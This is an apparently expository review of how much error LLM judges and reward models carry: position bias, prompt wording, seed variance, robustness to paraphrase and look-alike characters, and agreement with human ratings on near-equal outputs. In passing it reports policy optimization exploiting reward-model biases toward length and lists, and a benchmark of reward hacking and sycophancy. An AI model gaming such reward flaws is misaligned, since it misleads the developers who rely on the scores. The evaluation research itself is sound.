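Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study and also had the strongest position bias. If a developer always shows the outputs in the same order, this bias recurs in every run and looks like a preference for one output, whereas random ordering makes it look like noise. Showing each pair in both orders and combining the verdicts cancels the bias if it is equally strong in both orders.

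An answer's position affects a judge's verdict most when little else distinguishes the answers. For *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 pairs of answers that met the same checklist of requirements in different words. Three LLM judges compared each pair in both orders and could call a tie.

| Judge | Chose the same position both times | Chose the same answer both times | Called a tie in one order only |
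|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32 | 27 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5 | 0 | 21 |

All three judges called a tie every time when the two answers were exact copies of ordinary text, but the smaller two almost never did once the wording differed. No people rated these pairs, so the 27 answers that Qwen2.5 14B chose in both orders may have been better in some way the checklist didn't cover.

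A judge's preference for its own writing can look like position bias. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favored the first response in 72% of pairs. But GPT-4o-mini had also written the first response in every pair, and Yagubyan acknowledges that this could explain part of the result.

### Wording of the prompt

Yagubyan also wrote a second judging prompt with the same meaning and tried both on ten pairs. In 5 of 20 cases, the response that won most often differed between the two prompts. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to nearly 50%, and some of the differences must be run-to-run noise on close pairs.

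Trivial edits to the prompt can change how an LLM judge scores the same output. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tested seven judges at temperature 0 after adding typos or line breaks to the prompt, or replacing a few words with synonyms. Item response theory treats a rating as noisy evidence of an output's hidden quality. In this framework, a judge is stable if a given rating, such as 4, covers about the same range of quality under every version of the prompt. The paper allows the spread of quality within a rating to vary by up to 10%. For the fluency of summaries, it varied by 6% with GPT-4o and by 60% with GPT-4o-mini. No judge passed the paper's tests on every criterion.

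More detailed instructions often helped in that study, but asking the judge to reason step by step had mixed effects. When judges rated how natural a chatbot's replies were, adding this request to a detailed prompt cut the variation from 10% to 1% for GPT-4o but raised it from 21% to 47% for GPT-4o-mini.

Some changes to the wording of a judge's prompt alter the standard it applies. Usami and colleagues compared a neutral prompt with a stricter one on 102 pairs in which one answer was known to be better. The strict prompt lowered Qwen2.5 32B's share of correct choices from 82.4% to 58.8%. In an earlier test with a similar prompt, the lost choices had turned into ties. Neither prompt made the judge prefer one of two identical answers, so in this test the stricter wording made it miss real differences with no visible benefit.

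### Change of judge

Replacing the judge usually changes the results more than rerunning the same judge. Yagubyan's two judges came from the same company but favored the same response in only 22 of 29 pairs (kappa 0.51). In three of the seven disagreements, one judge called a tie.

Dalerci and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 score the same 200 outputs on several criteria. Scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs of one judge, depending on the criterion. The judges also ranked the outputs differently, so differences in strictness don't fully explain the variation. They often disagreed because they interpreted the task differently. For example, GPT-4o-mini marked an answer as unfaithful to its source if it claimed a causal link that the source did not state outright, whereas Llama accepted links that a reader could infer.

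*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports the most thorough measurements, and its hypotheses and analysis were registered before the data were collected. Twelve judges each scored 977 Brazilian school essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge's average score was 219 points higher than the harshest judge's. On English essays, the judges' averages had a spread of 15% to 33% of the scale, compared with a difference of about 1% between two trained human raters.

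Switching to a new version of the same judge also moved the average score in all five version changes in the study, by 19 points in the smallest case and by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. If a developer scores last month's outputs with the old version and today's with the new one, the gap between the scores includes this shift, whereas one judge's constant leniency would cancel out.

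### Pairwise winners with nearly equal scores

Yagubyan's judges also rated each response separately, 50 times, on a scale from 1 to 10. The mean ratings of the two responses in a pair differed by an average of only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yet the same judges regularly picked a winner when comparing responses in pairs. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise judging can turn weak or nonexistent differences into apparent preferences.

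The ratings suggest that many of the differences were weak but not absent. Single ratings varied with a standard deviation of about 0.60, so the smallest detectable gap is about 1.7 points with one rating per response and about 0.24 with 50. If the judges had seen no difference in any pair, noise alone would have produced an average gap of about 0.10 points, and the observed gaps are two to four times as large. Yagubyan found no significant difference, but tested whether one model's responses scored higher than the other's over all 29 pairs, so gaps in opposite directions would cancel.

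So the judges did reliably rate some of these responses differently, but by much less than a single rating could show. This fits *PersEvalBench*, where pairwise judging picked the better response in many pairs that had tied in pointwise rating. When one response wins a pairwise comparison despite nearly tied ratings, the preference may reflect a small difference that whole-point ratings are too coarse to register. Yagubyan collected no human judgments that could show whether people would share these preferences.

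### How many runs a stable verdict takes

Yagubyan used the 50 trials to work out how often a smaller number of runs would give the same majority verdict. A single run did so 86.6% of the time. It took about three runs to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. For the 15 pairs with the most flips, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%.

A simple calculation shows why close pairs are so expensive. Suppose a judge has to choose, its runs are independent, and it picks its favorite with the same probability each time:

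| Share of single runs that pick the favorite | Runs needed for the majority to pick it 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 |
| 80% | 7 |
| 70% | about 15 |
| 60% | about 65 |
| 55% | about 270 |

The judge needs the most runs on pairs where its preference is weakest. After 270 runs, a developer learns only that the judge slightly prefers one output. Yagubyan's analysis also uses the judge's own long-run verdict as the target, and that verdict could be wrong.

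### Consistent and wrong

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* measured how repeatable two small local judges were and how well their scores matched human ratings. Each judge scored 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave 97.3% of the responses the same score all three times, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But the correlation with the average rating from nine people, who agreed closely with one another, was only 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.34 for Qwen. Both judges' scores were also too high, by an average of 23 points for LLaMA and 9.5 for Qwen, so the more repeatable judge was less accurate.

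In the item response theory study, the gap between judges' reliability and their agreement with people was even wider for generated images. The judges' estimated reliability was 0.80 to 0.96, higher than for most text tasks, but their ratings of individual images had almost no correlation with people's ratings. The paper suggests that these judges may be measuring something other than what people mean by quality.

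More runs can't correct errors like these, because averaging removes only run-to-run noise. Yang and colleagues found that the correlation between errors in repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges sampled at temperature 0.7, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Five votes provide about as much evidence as 1.04 independent votes when the correlation is 0.95, and about as much as 1.3 when it is 0.70, so extra votes barely raised accuracy.

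Sunkavalli's essay data make it possible to put both kinds of error in points. The variance between runs was 1,877, a standard deviation of 43 points. The smallest detectable gap between two essays that a judge has scored once is therefore 1.96 × √2 × 43, or about 120 points. There was also a variance of 3,471 from judges who scored particular essays higher or lower than the other judges did, even after allowing for each judge's general leniency. This departure returns in every run. Taking the average of all 12 judges as the standard, it counts as persistent error, and the gap needed to exceed both kinds is larger:

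| Runs per essay | Smallest detectable gap, run-to-run noise only | With the judge's persistent departures added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 points | 203 points |
| 3 | 69 points | 177 points |
| 10 | 38 points | 168 points |
| Unlimited | 0 points | 163 points |

The panel's scores for two randomly chosen essays on the same topic would differ by about 132 points on average. Ten runs per essay are enough to separate a typical pair from run-to-run noise, but no number of runs by a single judge can rule out that the gap is peculiar to that judge. These figures are averages over the 12 judges, some of which were much noisier than others. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 would shrink the numbers in the middle column, since it removed 38% to 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge. But it changed no judge's average score by more than 9 points, so the harsh judges still gave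 lower scores than the others.

Even 163 points is probably too low, because an error that all 12 judges share looks like a property of the essay. Comparing the judges with human scorers suggests that they do share errors. Each judge's scores correlated at only 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores, though errors in the human scores explain some of the shortfall. When Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to correct each judge's average leniency, the typical error on other essays fell only from 191 points to 160. So most of the error came from disagreement with the human scores about particular essays, which does not cancel when one score is subtracted from another.

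## How much error is in a reward model's score?

A reward model returns practically the same number every time it scores an output, so repeated runs reveal almost nothing about its error, though they do show how noisy an LLM judge is. A reward model that only counted words would be just as repeatable. Researchers therefore measure how far the score moves when they change something that shouldn't matter, either by retraining the reward model on the same data or by rewording the output without changing its meaning.

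### Training the same reward model again

A reward model depends partly on its random seed, which determines details such as the starting weights and the order of the training data. Another seed would have produced a different and equally legitimate reward model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models differ across seeds. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes, varying only the seed. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds.

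For a given task and size, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, picked the preferred summary of a Reddit post in 71.4% of pairs on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points between models. But when they scored several new outputs for the same prompt, they often disagreed about which was best:

| Outputs scored | Same top choice, shared pretraining seed | Same top choice, different pretraining seeds |
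|---|---|---|
| 2 summaries | 85.9% | 78.1% |
| 16 summaries | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| 2 chatbot replies | 86.0% | 81.2% |
| 16 chatbot replies | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Two reward models with the same design, training data and accuracy but different pretraining seeds disagreed on how to rank about one pair in five. Larger models agreed no more often than the smallest ones, which agreed on 81.1% of pairs of summaries.

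These rates give a rough estimate of the smallest detectable gap, if score gaps follow a normal distribution. Two reward models' gaps with correlation r have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Agreement of 78.1% to 81.2% therefore implies a correlation of 0.77 to 0.83, which is the reliability of the gaps across retraining. The smallest detectable gap is 1.96 × √(1 − r) standard deviations of the gaps, or 0.81 to 0.93 standard deviations. Only 35% to 42% of pairs have a gap that large, and the choice of seed could plausibly account for the whole gap in the rest.

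Another result in the same paper supports this estimate. When a reward model picked the best of 16 summaries, it scored its choice 1.78 points above the average output. Reward models with other pretraining seeds scored the same summary 1.35 points above average, which is 76% of the original margin. For chatbot replies, they gave 81% of the original margin. Correlations of 0.77 for summaries and 0.83 for chatbot replies would produce almost exactly this shrinkage.

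Newer evidence on seeds is more limited. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) attached ten output layers to one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained them on the same roughly 50,000 preference pairs. For a typical response, the ten scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points. Some of that variation could be harmless, with each layer adding its own constant to all of a prompt's scores, but the gaps between chosen and rejected responses also varied.

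This experiment could understate the effect of full retraining because all ten layers shared one frozen base model, which excludes the differences in pretraining that mattered most in the T5 experiments. It could also overstate the effect, since the layers trained together for only half a pass through the data and some of the variation may come from unfinished training.

### Starting from a different base model

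Developers also choose which language model to turn into a reward model. Raters' preferences don't depend on that choice, so if changing the language model changes how outputs are ranked, at least one of the rankings doesn't match the raters' preferences.

In earlier work, Christian, Thompson and colleagues compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, one based on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Their follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), found the same tendency across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and Gemma-based models ranked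 words about relationships higher. The base models already differed in this way before reward training.

The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical data. The difference between reward models based on Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Those based on Qwen still differed from both after that many pairs.

This kind of question has no right answer, and people's answers would probably differ by taste, although the study collected no votes. At least part of the score gap between "Love" and "Freedom" therefore comes from a model's pretraining rather than from the raters whose choices it is supposed to predict.

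*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) presents contrary evidence. It found that base models began with distinct preferences, but reward training made them largely similar. The two findings can both be true if preference data override the base model's preferences on matters the data cover well and leave them intact elsewhere.

### Rewording the output

Retraining can't expose an error that every version of a reward model shares, but rewording sometimes can. For *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edits to pairs from RewardBench, the predecessor of REWARDBENCH 2. They then checked how often ten leading reward models of late 2024 still preferred the better response. Most of the edits below changed both responses in the same way, and all but the last also changed the prompt. Three of the models that give numerical scores had these accuracies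 before and after:

| Edit | Skywork, Llama 8B | InternLM2, 20B | Skywork, Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% | 85% → 82% |
| Typos from neighboring keys | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 83% → 66% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 83% → 68% |
| Look-alike characters | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 83% → 63% |
| Swapped answer formats in math | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 91% → 71% |

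Only some of these edits produce a text that people would call equivalent to the original. The clearest case is replacing characters with look-alikes, such as a Cyrillic "e" for a Latin one, because readers can't see any change. This substitution still lowered accuracy to near the 50% expected from guessing. The result is weak evidence about errors on ordinary text, because look-alike characters are rare in model outputs and break familiar words into token sequences that seldom appear in a language model's training data.

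Readers can see extra spaces around punctuation, but few would care much about them. Typos in 30% of the words make a response worse. They should not change the ranking, because both responses suffer equally, but the edited response is not equivalent to the original. Another edit adds the rejected program's code to the end of the chosen program, where it never runs, and vice versa. Both programs still work as before, so the ranking should not change here either, but they are not equivalent to the originals because a programmer would object to the clutter. This edit cut the accuracy of Skywork's Llama model from 93% to 15%.

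Paraphrases are the most relevant edit because they produce two ordinary texts with the same content. A fall in accuracy from 91% to 75% means the ranking changed in at least 16% of pairs, and possibly as many as 34%, because newly correct rankings offset newly wrong ones. But Llama 3 wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. A paraphrase can improve the worse response or blur the detail that made the other one better, and a change in ranking would then be correct. The fall in accuracy therefore probably overstates the error.

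In another respect, accuracy understates the error in a score. Both responses receive the same kind of edit, so any shift that affects their scores equally cancels out. Wu and colleagues found that some edits changed the scores drastically but barely changed accuracy. If only one of two equally good outputs had the edited feature, that shift would appear as a gap between their scores.

### Length, format and consistency

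A reward model's final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state. If longer answers tended to win in the training data, the parts of that state that correlate with length can gain a positive weight. Every long answer then gets a higher score, even if its length doesn't improve it.

The math results in the table show how format can affect scores. In RewardBench's math pairs, every correct solution gives its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one gives it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the formats lowered the scores of correct solutions and raised those of incorrect ones, although the mathematics was unchanged. InternLM2's accuracy didn't fall, so this error is avoidable.

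Reward models with different seeds can share such errors. In the chatbot data of Eisenstein and colleagues, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists, so raters showed no general preference for lists. Yet policy optimization raised the share of lists to roughly half with three of the five reward models, each from a different pretraining seed, and with the average of all five. It also doubled the length of summaries. Raters had a real but weak preference for slightly longer summaries, and the length bias started from there. Length bias can also arise without such a preference, since a reward model that Wu trained on random labels still partly ranked responses by length.

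Matching the lengths of outputs doesn't remove other biases. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys drafted or revised the good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each to add one flaw. The flawed versions were on average only 1% longer. Eight reward models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of test pairs. When the flaw was the removal of needed caveats, a Llama-based model with 3 billion parameters preferred the good answer in only 21% of pairs, which suggests that it rewards confidence even where a lawyer would want a caveat.

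These pairs show that a reward model's error in the score gap between two outputs can exceed the real difference in quality, since the model would otherwise rank every pair correctly. They can't show how large a gap it gives to equivalent outputs, because the outputs in each pair differ in quality by design.

Math reward models also give credit for consistent reasoning. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, had a reward model pick the best of eight solutions by a small Llama model, whose average accuracy on four benchmarks was 24.8% without selection:

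| What the reward model saw | Accuracy of the chosen solutions |
|---|---|
| Question and solution | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 32.2% |
| Solution with another problem's question | 24.0% |

About 70% of the gain remained when the question was removed. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent more than whether it answers the question, which may be too harsh. A solution usually repeats the problem's numbers, so a person could also spot many mistakes without seeing the question. A mismatched question eliminated the gain, so the model did compare the question and solution when it had both. But a model that relies on coherence will tend to overrate a coherent solution to a misread problem. This experiment doesn't test equivalence either, because removing or replacing the question changes what counts as a good answer.

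### Why accuracy reveals little about close pairs

Developers usually report a reward model's accuracy, but on clear pairs even a large error in the gap rarely changes which output scores higher. Suppose two reward models use the Bradley-Terry scale, and the error in their gaps has a standard deviation of 0.5 for one and 1.0 for the other:

| True gap | Share of people who prefer the better output | Correct order, error 0.5 | Correct order, error 1.0 |
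|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 95% | >99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1.1 | 75% | 99% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 66% | 58% |

On a benchmark of clear pairs, the two models would look equally good. On equivalent outputs, where the true gap is zero, they would give average score gaps of 0.4 and 0.8. These gaps correspond to a predicted 60% and 69% of people, respectively, preferring the higher-scored output.

Adding close pairs to the benchmark is of limited help, because people's votes on them are nearly random. When 55% of people prefer one output, even a perfect reward model matches a single person's vote only 55% of the time. The two models in the example would match it 51.6% and 50.8% of the time, so telling them apart would take about 30,000 votes.

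Actual reward models have the same problem. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained a reward model with five random seeds and tested each version on REWARDBENCH 2. The overall score varied by about 0.011, but the score on one part of the benchmark varied by 0.072. The paper interprets this as a sign that a reward model's ability to distinguish subtle differences depends heavily on the seed.

Reward models with similar average accuracy can also make very different errors. On RewardHackBench, a small Skywork model preferred the good answer in 67.5% of pairs and a small InternLM2 model in 70.0%. On pairs testing one kind of fake or unsupported authority, the Skywork model's rate was 34% and the InternLM2 model's was 94%. On pairs testing one kind of sycophancy, the rates were 94% and 51%.

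Equivalent outputs allow a more direct test, because any score gap between them is error in predicting people's choices.

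## Do scores separate outputs that people rate as equal?

The most direct evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which tested how reward models and LLM judges score responses of similar quality. The researchers used Infinity-Chat, a dataset they built of open-ended chatbot requests with 25 human judgments per item.

### Twenty-five raters per response

The researchers chose 50 requests with many acceptable answers, such as writing a metaphor about time. Language models often gave near-copies of each other's answers, so the researchers sorted the responses to each request into 15 clusters and took one from each. People rated these 750 responses from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 ratings in total. In a separate task, people compared 500 pairs of responses, casting 12,500 votes. They could call one response much better or slightly better, or call the two similar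 or hard to tell apart. In total, 2,296 people took part.

Six reward models that ranked high on RewardBench and two LLM judges, GPT-4o and the small open model Prometheus, scored the same responses. Each judge scored them with two sets of instructions. All the evaluators date from 2024.

Jiang and colleagues measured how closely the scores followed average human ratings, and how closely score gaps followed people's preferences within pairs. They then repeated this on responses of similar quality. For the ratings, they removed responses with unusually high or low averages, which left 598 under the strictest rule. For the pairs, they kept the 60% that people most often called similar. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement with people, and 0 would be no relationship:

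| Evaluator | All 750 responses | 598 similar responses | All 500 pairs | 300 similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Skywork v0.2, 27B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| QRM, 27B | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Skywork, 27B | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Nemotron, 70B | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o, rating overall quality | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

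The paper calls these Pearson correlations, which measure how well a straight line fits the data, in its text, but Spearman correlations, which compare only rank order, in every caption. It doesn't resolve the conflict, but the two usually differ little at values this low.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the evaluators are poorly calibrated on responses of similar quality, and argue that reward models give substantially different scores to responses that people consider equally good. The correlations fell, but they would have fallen for any imperfect evaluator, even one with no particular difficulty with similar responses.

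### Why the correlations had to fall

Suppose an evaluator's score is the true quality of a response plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.7. If quality has a standard deviation of 1.0, the correlation between score and quality is 1.0 / √(1.0² + 0.7²), or 0.82. Among responses so similar that quality has a standard deviation of only 0.3, the correlation is 0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.7²), or 0.39. The correlation falls, as reliability does, even though the evaluator is just as accurate.

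Statisticians call this effect range restriction and have a standard formula for it:

restricted correlation = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Here r is the correlation on the full set, and u is the standard deviation of the human ratings in the subset divided by their standard deviation in the full set.

Another of Jiang and colleagues' analyses makes it possible to test this explanation. From all 750 responses, they selected the 80%, 60% and 40% whose average ratings were closest together. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, u is about 0.66, 0.46 and 0.30 for these subsets. The formula then predicts these average correlations:

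| Share of responses kept | Reward models, predicted | Reward models, observed | LLM judges, predicted | LLM judges, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 0.33 | – | 0.31 |
| 80% | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Correlations vary by about 0.04 to 0.06 by chance in samples of 300 to 600 responses, so the predictions fit about as well as they could. Range restriction can explain the whole fall in correlation, so there is little evidence that the scoring is especially weak on similar responses.

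The correlation hardly fell when the researchers instead selected the most similar 40% of the responses to each prompt. For reward models it was 0.30, compared with 0.33 on the full set. Ratings still differed between prompts, so their overall range stayed wide. The correlations in the rating data also mix reward model scores from 50 prompts, although these scores are comparable only within a prompt. The pairs avoid this problem because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

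Chance variation in the human averages lowers the correlations further. If individual ratings of a response have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.2. Among responses with nearly equal averages, much of the ranking would be due to chance, and even a perfect evaluator could not predict that part.

On equivalent outputs, a good evaluator's scores should have no correlation with people's ratings, because there is no preference to predict. Correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, so a reward model that gave such outputs almost identical scores and one that gave them very different scores would both have a correlation near zero. The falling correlations therefore can't show that reward models give equivalent responses substantially different scores.

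### How large the gaps on equal pairs probably are

The low correlations on the full set of pairs are stronger evidence for that claim. If score gaps have a correlation of r with people's preferences, a share 1 − r² of the variance in the gaps is unrelated to those preferences. On a pair where people have no preference, the unrelated part is all that remains. The typical gap on such a pair should therefore be about √(1 − r²) times the typical gap on all pairs:

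| Correlation between score gaps and people's preferences | Typical gap on equal pairs, relative to all pairs |
|---|---|
| 0.95 (hypothetical) | 31% |
| 0.80 (hypothetical) | 60% |
| 0.40 (best of the six reward models) | 91% |
| 0.20 (average of the six) | 98% |

By this estimate, even the best of these reward models scored responses people liked equally nearly as far apart as any other two responses. The estimate assumes that the part of the score gap unrelated to people's preferences is about as large on equal pairs as on the rest. Even if noise in the votes caused a fifth of the variance in people's average preferences, the best model's figure would fall only from 91% to 89%.

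These gaps also seem larger than retraining error alone would produce. When Eisenstein and colleagues retrained reward models from different pretraining seeds, the choice of seed accounted for 17% to 23% of the variance in score gaps. If the same held here, the seed would explain only about a fifth to a quarter of the variance in gaps on equal pairs. The rest would appear with any seed, and could be persistent error, a taste that only some people share, or a real difference that the raters missed. This comparison is rough because it uses figures from older reward models on other tasks.

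A direct test would compare gap sizes on evenly split pairs with gap sizes on pairs where people clearly prefer one response, in units of the evaluator's smallest detectable gap. Three more checks could identify arbitrary preferences that range restriction does not explain:

- **Predicted votes.** A reward model whose gap predicts a 75% preference is wrong if the votes split evenly. The margin of error for one pair with 25 votes is about 20 percentage points, but for 100 such pairs together it is about 2.
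- **Slope.** Apart from the effect of voting noise, selecting close pairs doesn't change how much the score gap grows as people's preference gets stronger. A flatter slope among close pairs would reveal a real weakness.
- **Retraining.** If the favored response in an evenly split pair changes with the seed, the preference is arbitrary. If it stays the same, all versions of the model share it, rightly or wrongly.

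Jiang and colleagues rely on correlations instead, although their 25 votes per pair would be enough for the first two checks.

Their "similar" pairs also include many on which people did have a preference. The researchers used 56 ordinary language models to calculate each response's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to a model. None was trained to give reward scores for this test, yet low perplexity matched people's choices better than five of the six reward models did. Over all 500 pairs, the correlation between low perplexity and people's preferences was at least 0.31 for every language model. Among the 300 similar pairs, it was still 0.33 for the best one.

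People's votes on those 300 pairs therefore weren't random. The reward models may have given different scores to outputs that people find equivalent in some pairs, but they also failed to predict preferences that a cruder measure could.

### Pairs on which people disagree

Jiang and colleagues also tested the evaluators on pairs where people disagreed. They defined disagreement as

1 − (votes for the more popular response + half the tie votes) / all votes

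This formula doesn't distinguish conflict from indifference. If 25 people split 12 to 12 with one tie vote, disagreement is 0.5, the maximum. If all 25 vote for a tie, it is also 0.5, although everyone agrees. A vote of 20 to 5 gives 0.2. The measure depends only on the gap between the two responses' vote totals, so the pairs with the most "disagreement" are those with the closest votes.

Selecting the closest pairs narrows the range of human preferences by design. On the closest 65% of pairs, the best reward model's correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.17, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.24 to 0.03. If preferences are normally distributed, range restriction would predict about 0.22 and 0.12. GPT-4o's shortfall is larger, which could mean it has extra difficulty with contested pairs. But the margin of error is about 0.11, so the shortfall could also be due to chance.

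For single responses, the results varied across six measures of disagreement, although the researchers report that they were consistent. When responses were ranked by the share of people who did not give the most common rating, the reward models' average correlation was 0.36 on the 120 most disputed responses and 0.38 on the 30 most disputed, slightly above the 0.33 for all responses. With other measures, the correlation fell steeply, sometimes below zero. With only 30 responses, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.2 or more in either direction, so neither pattern is reliable.

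The 25 votes could still partly distinguish the two kinds of even split. Mostly tie votes suggest indifference, while many "much better" votes on both sides suggest conflicting tastes. Combining the two kinds of pair hides whether a large score gap separates outputs that people find equivalent or matches one group's preference.

### Questions with several correct answers

The Ties subset of REWARDBENCH 2 uses questions with several verifiably correct answers instead of relying on votes. To do well, an evaluator must score every correct answer above every incorrect one and keep the spread in scores among correct answers smaller than their margin over incorrect ones.

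Malik and colleagues limit the spread of scores among correct answers because a model trained on the scores with reinforcement learning should have a stronger incentive to give a correct answer than to favor one correct answer over another.

Among the 21 leading evaluators that Malik and colleagues list, Ties scores ranged from 67.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 90.6 for LMUnit, an LLM judge built on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The best evaluator overall on the benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, scored 81.2 on Ties. Larger models seemed to score higher, as two of the researchers' own reward models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, scored 76.4 and 88.3.

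A reward model can pass this test and still score one correct answer much higher than another. Suppose it gives "red" a score of 7.0 as a color of the rainbow and "indigo" 4.0, with the other correct colors in between, and gives the best wrong answer 0.5. Every correct answer scores at least 3.5 above every wrong one, which is more than the spread of 3.0 among the correct answers. On the Bradley-Terry scale, however, a gap of 3.0 corresponds to a prediction that 95% of people would prefer "red" to "indigo". Best-of-n sampling would select "red" whenever it appeared.

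The test thus requires score gaps among correct answers to be smaller than the gap between correct and wrong answers, but they can still be large. It also becomes easier to pass as the wrong answers get worse, because blatant errors widen the gap between correct and wrong answers. It doesn't compare the spread among correct answers with the evaluator's own error.

Success on these questions doesn't carry over to open-ended ones. Four of the reward models in Infinity-Chat scored between 81.8 and 86.2 on Ties in Malik and colleagues' results. On the Infinity-Chat pairs, the correlation between their score gaps and people's preferences was only 0.05 to 0.25. A reward model can give similar scores to red and green as colors of the rainbow, but different scores to two metaphors about time that people find equally good.

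### Close pairs in speech

Research on synthetic speech provides another test, because listeners have long rated recordings on a common scale. In *From Scores to Preferences*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used six sets of these ratings to form pairs of clips. They treated the clip with the higher average rating as better, however small the difference, and trained several types of reward model to pick it.

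The best model was right on 80.0% of all test pairs. Its error rate was 40% or more on the pairs with the closest human ratings and fell sharply as the difference in ratings grew. The researchers conclude that reward models have trouble with fine differences in speech quality.

Some of those errors may be in the labels. If eight listeners rate each clip, and individual ratings of a clip have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two clips' averages has a standard error of 0.5 points. A clip whose average is 0.1 points higher then has about a 58% chance of being truly better, assuming that small and large true differences are equally common. Even a perfect evaluator would disagree with the label on about 42% of such pairs.

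Under the same assumptions, a perfect evaluator would match about 68% of labels on pairs that differ by up to 0.5 points. In the examples Cao and colleagues give, the models that write an assessment before scoring matched between 57% and 63% of labels on such pairs, so they had some room to improve. When the researchers changed the training to give extra credit for correct choices on close pairs and a smaller penalty for wrong ones, accuracy rose by 1.7 to 3.3 percentage points. At least some of the errors therefore came from the models.

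Both results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the models' score gaps on the closest pairs were appropriately tiny or large enough to indicate overconfidence.

### Why evaluators rarely call ties

Evaluators could avoid meaningless gaps by calling a tie, but reward models almost never give exact ties. LLM judges vary more. GPT-5 called a tie in only 3.9% of pairs in the pairwise test described earlier, while the largest of Usami and colleagues' judges called a tie in both presentation orders for 34 of 60 pairs of answers that met the same checklist.

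The rules for scoring evaluators discourage ties. Cao and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the better clip gets a strictly higher score, so a tie counts as wrong. An evaluator that can't tell which clip is better does better by guessing, which is right half the time, than by giving a tie. This rule may also favor reward models with finely graded scores over models that rate clips from 1 to 10 and therefore tie more often.

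*IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats ties more leniently in its benchmark of research ideas. A tie earns half a point, the same as a random guess earns on average, so an evaluator with a 55% chance of being right still does better on average by choosing a winner. A tie can never earn full credit, because every pair has a designated winner.

Including only clear winners makes sense because many labels would otherwise be close to random. Many of the pairs match an idea from an accepted conference paper with one from a rejected paper, and Xin and colleagues required average reviewer scores to differ by at least 0.5 points. Other pairs come from citation counts, where the winner needed at least twice the loser's citation rate. Because of these rules, the benchmark cannot show what an evaluator does when two ideas are equally good.

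Xin and colleagues present clear separation between scores as a strength of their reward model. They compared ideas from four groups of papers, ranging from strong rejections to papers selected for special presentation. Their model separated the groups most clearly, while most others did poorly at distinguishing the better ideas. Clear separation is an advantage when the groups differ in quality, but this result doesn't show that the model gives similar scores to equally good ideas within a group. A developer who prefers widely separated scores in general could choose a model that exaggerates small differences.

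The general-purpose reward models in the same study show that a score gap can mean little outside familiar material. The Skywork model that led REWARDBENCH 2 scored the accepted paper's idea higher in only 50.4% of pairs, so its score gaps carried almost no information about which idea reviewers preferred. When experts compared ideas by people with ideas by language models, its scores matched their preferences only 21% of the time. Xin and colleagues attribute such low figures to a strong bias toward AI-generated text.

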